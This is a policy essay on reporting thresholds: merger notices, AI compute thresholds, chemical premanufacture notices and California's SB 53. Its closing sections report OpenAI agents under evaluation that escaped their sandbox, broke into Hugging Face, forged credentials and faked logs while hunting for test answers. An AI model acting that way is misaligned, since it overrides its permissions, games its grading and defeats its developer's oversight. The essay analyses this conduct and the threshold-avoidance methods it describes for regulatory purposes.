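If two of ten equal-sized clinics merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If a town's only two clinics merge and each has half the patients, it rises by 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000.

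The FTC intervened in reportable takeovers more often the more concentrated the market would become. In the most extreme cases, it made the companies give up clinics almost 90% of the time. It almost never intervened in takeovers that were exempt from reporting, even when they created a monopoly. Wollmann estimates that exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%, all else equal.

Patients did worse after exempt takeovers that raised the index by more than about 500 points. Survival fell by two percentage points, from 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose by four percentage points, from 64%. Both rates are adjusted for patients' risk and had been stable before the takeovers.

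Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate what would have happened if every takeover had been reportable. The estimated benefit, from better health, is about $2.1 billion, and the extra cost to the agencies is $10 million. The calculation assumes that officials would have treated small deals as they treated large ones, and it leaves out the companies' own filing costs. But those costs would cancel the benefit only if they averaged about $1 million for each exempt clinic.

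Dialysis may be an unusually favourable case for small-deal notices, because its markets are tiny and its customers are already ill. Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* covers most industries outside finance and utilities. It compares 483 takeovers of listed companies up to $50 million below the reporting threshold with 469 up to $50 million above it. Relative to their assets, the combined companies did 14% less research and obtained 34% fewer patents after unreported mergers than after reported ones. Buyers in unreported mergers were also 21 percentage points more likely to close the target's sites within three years, and concentration rose by almost 11% more.

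These figures are correlations between groups that differed in several ways. But the effects on research, patents and concentration went in the same direction when Aggarwal and Baxamusa compared deals before and after the 2001 amendment, and when they limited the analysis to 201 deals within $10 million of the threshold.

An efficient merger might also reduce research, if both companies had been paying for the same work. To test this, Aggarwal and Baxamusa looked at the merged companies' rivals. A more efficient competitor should hurt rivals' profits, but after unreported mergers the rivals became more profitable and cut their own research, which suggests weaker competition. Aggarwal and Baxamusa do not claim to have settled the effect on overall welfare, because they cannot tell whether all the lost research would have been worthwhile.

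They also looked for deals priced to stay under the threshold, which would cluster just below it. They found no such clustering for listed companies but, like Kepler, Naiker and Stewart before them, found a lot for private companies. The owner of a private company can accept a low official price and take the difference in another form, such as an inflated salary after the merger.

### A $20 billion deal with no filing

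Under Rule 801.90 in merger law, the agencies must disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid a filing, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The rule's reach is uncertain. Wollmann describes manipulation of deal values as forbidden. The law firm HSF Kramer argues in a 2026 analysis that companies may price a deal just under the threshold, even expressly to avoid a filing, because the buyer has acquired less than the reportable amount. The two views are compatible if Wollmann means disguised payments, which make the true price higher than the stated one.

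A company can also avoid a filing by choosing a kind of deal that the law does not count, whatever its price. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced an agreement with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running trained models. Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, its president and many other key employees. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the price at $20 billion, while Reuters puts it at $17 billion in *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

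Either figure is more than 120 times the 2026 reporting threshold, yet Nvidia and Groq apparently filed nothing. Hiring people is not an acquisition, and the FTC office that administers the rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for filing purposes.

Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive on March 19, 2026. They argued that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name", cited the avoidance rule, and asked why Nvidia had not bought the company outright. Groq may still license its technology to others, but the senators expected that technology to fall behind now that the people who developed it work for Nvidia.

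HSF Kramer doubts that the avoidance rule applies. Groq still runs a cloud service and can license its designs to anyone, and the firm finds none of the pretence seen in earlier cases. In 2016, for example, Canon paid Toshiba $6.1 billion for a medical equipment business before filing, while a company created for the purpose held the voting shares until the agencies had finished their review. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the case. FTC staff later proposed a test that asks whether the benefit motivating the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Under that test, the Groq case depends largely on why Nvidia preferred a licence, a question the senators had asked.

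Other technology companies have made similar deals, which lawyers call "acquihires". Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) complained about several of them to the FTC and the Justice Department in February, a few weeks after the FTC's chair announced that his agency would investigate the practice. In September, Reuters relayed a New York Times report that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid scrutiny. According to the report, the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers.

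Nvidia's deal with Groq was so well known that the Justice Department learned of it without a filing and opened an investigation soon after the announcement. But without a filing, the government lost the waiting period and the documents that come with one. By mid-March 2026, before the senators sent their letter to Nvidia, the company had announced a processor that used Groq's technology.

### The case for counting computation

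Lawmakers regulating AI face the same choice of what to count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why training compute looked like a good measure. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments can look for them. Developers can use scaling laws to predict how capable a model will be from what goes into it, and regulators can do so roughly. Only a few rich companies can afford large training runs, so a high threshold exempts everyone else.

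*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer attention. Such a filter does not have to measure danger accurately. If the only duty that follows is to send a notice, missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than including a harmless one, which adds little burden.

How often dangerous activity stays outside a notification threshold depends on two conditions set out in *The Closing Window* (2026). Advanced models must need large clusters that somebody monitors, and the models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives reason to doubt the second condition. It compares the computation needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with that needed for ordinary business and academic work. Existing limits are too high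 to stop the harmful campaigns, and limits low enough to stop them would disrupt much of the ordinary work.

The comparison concerns rules that restrict access to computing, and a duty to notify would be less disruptive. But an agency that lowered its threshold this far would have to find a few dangerous projects among many ordinary ones. This problem is easier to handle for dialysis mergers, because a legislature can require notices of small mergers in a single industry where it knows they do harm. A count of computing operations does not show what a small model is for.

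### Getting more from less training

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss four ways for a developer to improve a model while staying under a training threshold:

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to help train a new one, for instance through distillation | Up to 10 times less training compute |
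| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20–76% less training compute |
| More inference compute | Lets the finished model do much more computation on each task | Usually about 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more computation in use |

The estimates are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes. The problem with fine-tuning has also largely gone away, since California and the EU both count it.

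More careful counting does not solve the rest of the problem, because the developer actually uses fewer operations. Suppose a model would take 2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch. If distillation cuts that by a factor of ten, the total falls to 2 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but above Europe's. If the developer instead relies on extra inference and cuts training operations by a factor of 100, the total falls to 2 × 10^24, which is below both.

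Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) trace its importance to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem before answering, and the model generally did better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Within months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the small models crossed 10^26 operations.

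None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attaches a duty to inference. A company could hardly afford to spend 1,000 times more on inference for every answer it gives to millions of customers, but it might well do so for a few valuable tasks of its own, such as research on its next model. That extra inference would not count toward a training threshold.

Capability and risk also depend on what surrounds the model. Developers combine several models with software that lets the models use tools and act over long periods, and a company can improve this software without any training. Caputo points out that the AI Act's threshold applies to a "model", though systems and agents may be replacing individual models as the main source of risk.

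Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a harder case, in which a company uses a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model of that design with less compute than the threshold. Should the law cover the new model because of how the company found the design? They think such questions can be answered, but each state might answer them differently.

A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that pace, a tenfold increase, the difference between the European and Californian thresholds, takes about 20 months. Models well behind the frontier will eventually exceed both unless the thresholds are raised, much as inflation pushed ordinary deals over the old $15 million threshold. The Commission can amend the European figure without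 new legislation. Wollmann's results suggest that it is risky to raise a threshold just to reduce the number of notices, without checking what the smaller cases contain.

### Setting the threshold on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the duty to large developers than to large models. It might cover a company based on its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

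A spending test depends much less on whether the money goes on pre-training, reinforcement learning or failed experiments, so a change of technique does not easily take a company outside the law's scope. Nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model. The duties can also cover matters not tied to a particular model, such as how the company protects its algorithmic secrets or guards against sabotage by its own staff.

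California already uses a company test in part. Developers must submit the internal-use summaries only if they have revenue above $500 million and have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. But revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money and sells almost nothing, so spending would be a better one.

Any threshold based on company size will miss a small developer with a dangerous model. It also gives companies a reason to restructure to stay below it, as has happened under merger law. In 1987 the British construction group Beazer wanted to buy Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. According to HSF Kramer, Beazer bought $14.8 million of Koppers shares, just under the $15 million threshold then in force. Meanwhile, it formed a partnership with two financial institutions, and the partnership then bought more shares.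 No partner held half of the partnership, so it had no parent company under the rules. It was also too new to have a regular balance sheet, so on paper it was too small to have to file. Beazer later paid a $760,000 penalty.

HSF Kramer thinks a similar structure would be lawful if the owners did not plan to change it afterwards. An AI company could try something comparable by spreading its spending across joint ventures, or by paying a separate laboratory for a licence to a finished model. A spending threshold would therefore need a rule for adding together the spending of related companies.

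The two kinds of threshold work better together than alone. A company test suits continuing duties, such as reports on internal use, and would cover a known developer whose latest model needed unusually little training. A compute test can cover a newcomer that trains one very large model before it has much of a business.

### What AI developers have actually done

Developers routinely use methods that get more capability from less training. Leading companies' models can also fall below the higher of the two thresholds, California's 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that had crossed 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, and no known model that had crossed 10^26. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If that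 is right, GPT-5 was about a third below California's threshold.

GPT-5 is not evidence of avoidance, because OpenAI released it in August 2025, after the American reporting plan had lapsed and before California enacted SB 53, when no legal duty applied at 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how developers could avoid thresholds, and Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that companies may keep models just under one, but neither pair identifies a developer that has done so to escape a duty. The closest documented behaviour in the AI industry involves mergers, and the government has not established that Nvidia broke the merger rule.

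Another predicted method is to split a training run across many small clusters, which *The Closing Window* treats as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model without attracting attention. This could take a company outside a duty based on cluster size, such as one half of the American proposal of 2024. It would not change the number of operations in the run, so a company that split its training and did not report a run above the operations threshold would still be breaking the law.

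The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators depend on companies' own compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking whether anyone has circumvented a threshold. Motive would also be hard to prove. A distilled model is cheaper to run, and customers will pay for a model that reasons well, so developers have good commercial reasons to distill models and to improve their reasoning. Under the test that FTC staff proposed after the Canon case, choosing distillation to save money would not count as avoidance, even if the company also escaped having to file a notice. An avoidance rule like the one for mergers could catch a developer that labelled one training run as two, but it would not cover efficient methods that companies have reason to adopt anyway.

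## When firms must report only what they already know

Some laws require a firm above a reporting threshold to hand over information it already has, and others require it to produce information it would otherwise lack. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin 2010) points out, for example, that American carmakers must measure the fuel economy of their cars and report the results to EPA. A company that notifies EPA of a new chemical, however, has to include only existing tests, so it can submit the notice without ever having tested whether the chemical is toxic.

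A duty to produce information reveals only what the required tests cover. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of mattresses. Manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but they need not test it for longer or find out whether the smoke is poisonous. A duty to hand over existing information needs no list of tests and costs firms much less. But the regulator then depends on what firms have chosen to find out, and the duty itself may affect that choice.

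### What chemical companies put in their notices

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company had to submit the test data it held and describe other data that it knew of or could reasonably find. But the Act did not let EPA demand tests simply because a chemical was new. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, did require specified tests for new chemicals, and further tests as production grew.

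The first detailed study of the American notices was the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983). The office, which advised Congress on science, examined 740 notices, including every one that EPA had received in the programme's first two years, and looked for 45 items of information in each. It found the following:

| Information | Share of notices |
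|---|---|
| Identity, expected volume, uses, workers exposed and disposal | More than 90% for each |
| By-products | 67% |
| Physical or chemical properties beyond those the Act specified | 96% |
| At least one item about toxicity | 53% |
| Any test related to cancer, birth defects or mutations | 17% |

Companies nearly always supplied the facts they needed to make and sell the chemical. They were much less likely to have information that required a separate, expensive test, even on the three kinds of harm in the last row, which Congress had singled out in the Act.

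Notices still contained little test data two decades later. GAO reported in 2005 that, by EPA's estimate, most had none and only about 15% had health or safety data. Companies had not necessarily begun to test less, because the 1983 study counted any item about toxicity and EPA may have used a narrower definition.

Companies had a reason not to test, because some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take more than a year. By 2005 companies had withdrawn their notices for more than 1,600 of 32,000 new chemicals, sometimes after EPA indicated that it would require testing or restrict the chemical. An EPA official told GAO that companies may have doubted they would recover the cost of the tests.

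It is harder to say whether companies were also avoiding bad news. The Office of Technology Assessment found more toxicity data for consumer products than for other chemicals, and more for non-polymers than for polymers, which tend to be less hazardous. That is roughly what one would expect if companies tested where the risk seemed greatest. But about 30% of the notices for non-polymers meant for consumer use, with planned production above 10,000 kilograms a year, still had no toxicity data. The study did not examine whether the missing data would have changed EPA's decisions.

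### Predicting toxicity from similar molecules

Without test results, EPA predicted a chemical's effects from its structure. Its scientists looked for tested chemicals with similar key parts and inferred from them how the new one would behave. They then used the company's own figures for production, uses and releases to estimate how much of the new chemical people and wildlife would encounter. EPA combined the predicted effects with the estimated exposure to decide which chemicals needed a closer look.

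In 1993 EPA and the European Union checked how well EPA could predict a chemical's properties without test results, as GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) describes. For 144 chemicals, European officials sent EPA the kind of information that an American notice would contain, then compared EPA's predictions with the results of tests that European law required. EPA was right about biodegradation (whether living things would break the chemical down) for 93% of the chemicals, but about vapour pressure for only 63% and boiling point for 50%. Vapour pressure measures how readily a substance evaporates, so an error in predicting it can lead to a large error in estimating how much workers inhale.

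EPA maintained, based on limited validation studies, that its models were useful for screening and more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a dangerous chemical. The European officials were impressed by EPA's predictions of short-term toxicity to fish, but found that EPA tended to underestimate the severity of harm from repeated doses. EPA's reassurance is therefore least convincing for harms that develop slowly, which are also among the most expensive to test for. The method was weakest for molecules unlike any tested before. One EPA official told GAO that he was uncomfortable using it in such cases but had no alternative.

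EPA discovered one of its mistakes by luck. In 1990 a company submitted a notice for a chemical with the generic name dialkyldialkoxysilane. EPA predicted that it could damage the liver and lungs, but imposed no controls because it expected little exposure. The next year a second manufacturer submitted a notice for the same chemical and included test results. The true vapour pressure was 100 times EPA's prediction, so workers could inhale much more of the chemical. EPA then found an unreasonable risk and proposed controls on new uses.

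EPA reviewed the second notice only because the first company had not yet started production, after which the chemical would no longer have counted as new. The case also shows a flaw in the incentives, because the evidence for restrictions came from the company that had tested, while the other company received none.

### Forecasts that companies did not have to update

A premanufacture notice also contains forecasts, which go out of date even if they were honest. A company might expect to make a few tonnes of a chemical for use inside a factory, then find a large market in household cleaners. Under the system GAO examined in 2005, the company normally did not have to tell EPA about the change. Its original estimates of volume, use and exposure did not bind the company.

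EPA could require another notice by issuing a rule that defined certain uses of a chemical as "significant new uses". By 2005 it had done so for about 570 of the 32,000 chemicals, or roughly 2%. For some others, it ordered toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume, an approach similar to Europe's. But EPA had to act chemical by chemical, so firms did not have to update most of their forecasts.

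Companies could also revise their forecasts during the review. GAO describes one company that learned EPA was worried about releases of its chemical into rivers and lakes, then submitted a revised manufacturing process that cut the predicted releases by 90 percent. Another company told EPA that its chemical would have a narrower use than it had first stated. In both cases EPA could no longer support its original concerns and took no action. Some such changes may have been real improvements, which would be a good result for a notification system. But EPA officials believed that companies had made some of them to avoid regulation, and the revised estimates were no more binding than the old ones.

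Under the 2016 amendment, a company can still submit a notice without having tested the chemical. But EPA can now order tests when it needs them to review a notice, and a company that knows very little about the chemical can no longer count on starting production after 90 days.

### The dispute over the merger form

The premerger filing also requires only existing information, so companies need not commission a study of competition if they don't have one. Few boards will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a company without asking who its competitors are, so ignorance is less of a problem here than with chemicals, although executives can still keep their franker opinions out of writing.

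A longer form, which took effect in February 2025, required companies to write some new material for the FTC and the Justice Department, explaining their reasons for the deal and describing where their products competed and whether either company supplied the other. They also had to submit more existing documents, including some prepared for the supervisor of the deal team. The agencies argued that mergers had become much more complicated since the 1970s, and that their staff were using up the short waiting period collecting basic facts. The FTC estimated that the changes would add an average of 68 hours of work to each filing. Business groups objected that all filers would have to pay for this, even though most mergers raise no competition concerns.

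The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form, ruling that the FTC had not shown that the benefits justified the costs. After an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling, the FTC went back to the old form in March 2026. The agencies have since asked for public comments on the form.

Describing two companies' overlapping products takes lawyers' time but, unlike a toxicity test, usually requires no new research, because somebody in the company already knows the answer. The longer form mainly meant that companies could no longer omit a fact just because nobody had written it down. Compulsory testing would be a much bigger step towards a duty to produce information.

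### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

In Polinsky and Shavell's model of firms that sell to consumers, a duty to disclose test results can lead the firms to run fewer tests.

Suppose that a product causes either no harm or $40 of harm per unit, with equal probability. Neither the firm nor its customers know which, unless the firm tests it. The customers bear the harm, so they subtract the amount they expect from what they are willing to pay. The product costs nothing to make. If it were harmless, the firm could sell 100,000 units at a price of zero and would lose 1,000 sales for each dollar it added to the price. The firm's best available profit is then:

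profit (in thousands of dollars) = (100 − expected harm per unit)² ÷ 4

If the law requires disclosure, the calculation is simple:

1. A firm that does not test leaves its customers expecting $20 of harm, the average of $0 and $40. It makes $1.6 million.
2. A firm that tests makes $2.5 million if the news is good and $900,000 if it is bad, for an average of $1.7 million.
3. The test is therefore worth $100,000 to the firm, before its cost.

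If disclosure is voluntary, a firm will publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they cannot tell a firm with a bad result from a firm that never tested. Suppose half of all firms test. Of every four firms, two have not tested, one publishes a good result, and one hides a bad result. The three silent firms' products cause an average of $26.67 of harm per unit, so each of those firms makes about $1.34 million.

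| | Firm must disclose | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after good news | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Profit after bad news | $0.9 million | $1.34 million |
| Profit without a test | $1.6 million | $1.34 million |
| Value of testing, before its cost | $0.1 million | $0.58 million |

The right to stay silent makes testing more valuable to a firm. The firm can withhold bad results, so they do less damage, and not testing hurts it more because its customers suspect that it is hiding something.

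Now suppose that half the firms can test for $150,000 and the other half would have to pay $1 million. Nobody tests under mandatory disclosure, but under voluntary disclosure the first half do, and customers learn that one product in four is safe. Customers therefore have less information when disclosure is mandatory.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. In the example, mandatory disclosure is about 1% better, even though no firm tests under it. Voluntary disclosure leads customers to buy too much from firms with hidden bad results and too little from firms that have not tested, and the tests cost money. Firms may also test too much when they can hide the results. Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that a party with all the bargaining power will often spend more on information than is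 best for society.

### When the argument fails

The argument depends on several assumptions, and a regulator can change some of them.

- The firm can choose not to test. If the law requires a particular test, a duty to disclose the result cannot discourage it. Polinsky and Shavell think that regulators know too little to specify every useful test, so some choice will usually remain.
- The test is expensive compared with what the firm gains from it. In the example, a firm that could test for less than $100,000 would do so under either rule.
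- Not testing looks innocent. Under mandatory disclosure, customers in the model assume that an untested product is merely average. If firms have hunches about their own products, customers should suspect those that choose not to look.
- The firm does not pay for the harm. Under strict liability, it must compensate its customers however careful it was. They no longer care about the risk, so both disclosure rules have the same effect. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing and the original argument still holds.
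- The government can find out what the firm knows, at least some of the time. Otherwise the firm can hide a bad result despite the duty to disclose it.

In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) had already studied the special case in which testing is free. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if testing costs nothing, customers know that every firm has tested and infer that silent firms have bad results. The silent firm with the best result then gains by revealing it, which makes the remaining firms look worse. This repeats until practically every firm has disclosed, so a legal duty to disclose would add little.

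Real customers may be less suspicious. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by the economists Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which people revealed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. The argument would still hold if the customers in the example ignored silence altogether and still expected $20 of harm. A test would then be worth $450,000 to a firm that could hide the result, compared with $100,000 to one that could not.

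When a firm reports to a regulator, the regulator's reaction matters in place of the customers', specifically how it treats a firm with a bad result compared with one that has no result. Before 2016, a chemical company without data could usually start production after 90 days, while one with a bad result risked controls. The 2016 amendment narrowed that gap by making a lack of information grounds for restriction.

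### Tests for dangerous AI capabilities

AI developers run evaluations to test, for example, whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack by itself. Good evaluations need experts, computing power and time before release. A bad result may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a product, and if it must also report the result, it has another reason not to run the evaluation. But the company may want to learn about a problem before its customers or attackers do, and a reassuring result is useful publicity.

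Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial (red-team) testing. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept more detailed standards, which Kodama and Chen summarise. Evaluators should have enough staff, computing power and documentation, and the code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Where appropriate, they should also be able to examine the model's internal workings and use a version with few safeguards. Independent outside evaluators should also test the model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

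These details matter because a company can run a test and still learn very little. If a model's safeguards make it refuse every question about viruses, evaluators may not discover how much information it could give without them. A company that wanted to avoid bad news could run a quick test like this and truthfully report that it had found nothing alarming. Specifying the evaluators' access and time makes this harder, whereas merely requiring an evaluation would not prevent it.

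California's SB 53 does not prescribe any tests. On its own, the duty to send summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use would reward companies for not assessing that risk, since they would then have nothing to summarise. The framework that large developers must publish partly reduces this problem. As Kodama and Chen explain, developers are legally bound by the commitments they make in it, so a company that promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and then skips the test can face a fine.

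The company still writes its own promise, so it can commit to "assess" a risk without naming a test, or leave itself room to decide when a test is needed. Frontier developers below the law's revenue threshold have neither duty. The 2024 American proposal was also a reporting rule, but officials could have asked follow-up questions about missing tests.

Liability is unlikely to solve the problem for the worst risks. Strict liability works in Polinsky and Shavell's model because the firm pays for all the harm. An AI company cannot pay for more harm than its assets and insurance will cover, and a catastrophe could cost much more than that.

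Polinsky and Shavell's result is a prediction from a model. It does not establish that any AI company has tested less. The effect would be difficult to measure because a researcher would need to know which evaluations companies ran before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, including those they never published. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had also signed the European code, which pushes them to test more, so their total testing could rise even if the Californian duty discouraged some of it. The effect might be easier to see in what companies choose to test, for instance if they dropped evaluations of internal use that the European standards did not require.

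California normally requires developers to file an incident report when a model deceptively evades their controls, but Kodama and Chen note that developers don't have to report deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This exception removes one reason not to run such evaluations.

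## Which AI incidents must be reported

A phrase in SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" excludes deception that occurs in tests meant to provoke it. Developers must report an event to California only if it fits that definition, so the wording largely determines which events officials hear about.

The definition had its first serious test in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack it. Even so, according to Cal OES, OpenAI did not have to report the event.

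### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of event that a developer must report:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
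- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

As in the summaries of internal use, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

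These severity thresholds are uneven. If a developer loses control of a model, a single bodily injury, even a minor one, makes the event reportable. But if the only harm is to property, it must exceed $1 billion. A model could escape and steal $900 million, and the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

Late amendments to the bill added the injury condition to both loss of control and unauthorised access to weights, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Under the earlier wording, the break-in at Hugging Face might well have counted as a loss of control.

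A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This shorter deadline provides limited early warning because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. For example, if a model escapes and starts interfering with a hospital's computers, the event isn't a reportable loss of control until the model injures somebody. Before then, the 24-hour duty applies only if the event meets the deception part of the definition.

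The report can be brief. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the state's form to cover the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, whether the incident involved internal use, and the reasons it qualifies. A developer therefore has to interpret the definition before reporting. It may amend the report later if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports.

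### From the first message to the public disclosure

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on July 21, that it had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, without the safeguards that normally stop them. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26. Axios reported the June 27 alert in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An "agent" here is a copy of a model that works through a task using software tools.

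| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, one left a message for others in an internal software service | |
| May 26 | One reached the internet without permission | In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
| June 26–27 | They gained administrator access to the internal service | A security tool raised an alert; staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue |
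| July 4–8 | Their heavy activity put the service out of action | OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| July 8–10 | They got back online, entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and found Hugging Face credentials | |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it |
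| July 13–19 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16; an OpenAI alert on July 19 led to an investigation |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, notified Hugging Face and made its role public |

The agents were looking for answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. Many already had the correct answer to their task but kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading software would also check how they had found it.

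Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement, and did not yet know which AI model was behind it. Its record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more during other evaluations. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

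### What Cal OES told the Assembly

Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said the companies that disclosed incidents had done so voluntarily. His office, he said, was still evaluating the law's thresholds and had begun briefing developers on what they must report. Asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal, Snow did not give a number.

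He also did not specify which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had said earlier in the hearing that no company met the law's thresholds when the law passed. She then listed the compute and financial tests alongside those for injury and damage. If OpenAI had trained the models with 10^26 operations or fewer, they would not be frontier models, and none of the four parts could apply. OpenAI describes the unreleased research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part, but this does not establish how many operations OpenAI used to train either model.

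A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This suggests that the agency was thinking about the type of event.

Even if both models were frontier models, three parts of the definition clearly do not cover the break-in:

- Weights: OpenAI's account does not describe anyone taking or changing a model's weights, and neither company has reported an injury.
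- Catastrophic harm: the agents' conduct was of the right type, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the reported harm came nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion.
- Loss of control: OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, told the committees that the term has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not yet classify the incident. SB 53 does not define it. In any case, without an injury this part does not apply.

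A loss of control at Hugging Face would have been reportable if it had caused one bodily injury. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that a loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but she was combining the rule's separate parts on loss of control and catastrophic harm.

### Whether the agents deceived their developer

The deception part, which requires no injury, received little attention. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, describes the reporting duty as covering only death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a similar summary and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

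The text of SB 53 is more open to argument, partly because there is evidence of deception. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that agents had sometimes tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026). Mission Local reported that outside investigators found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's own timeline also includes forged administrator credentials. Exploiting a software flaw to get past a control is not necessarily deceptive, but it is much harder to argue that faking logs and forging credentials are not.

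KQED's reading of the evaluation exception is also doubtful. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure attacks on software inside the test, so on a literal reading the exception does not apply. OpenAI could reply that attacks on the test environment should not be surprising, because it had reduced the models' safeguards and asked them to find complex ways to attack software. But this reply would not cover what agents did in May, when they were in training and not under evaluation. The exception also covers only deception, so if a model injured somebody during an evaluation, the loss of control would still be reportable.

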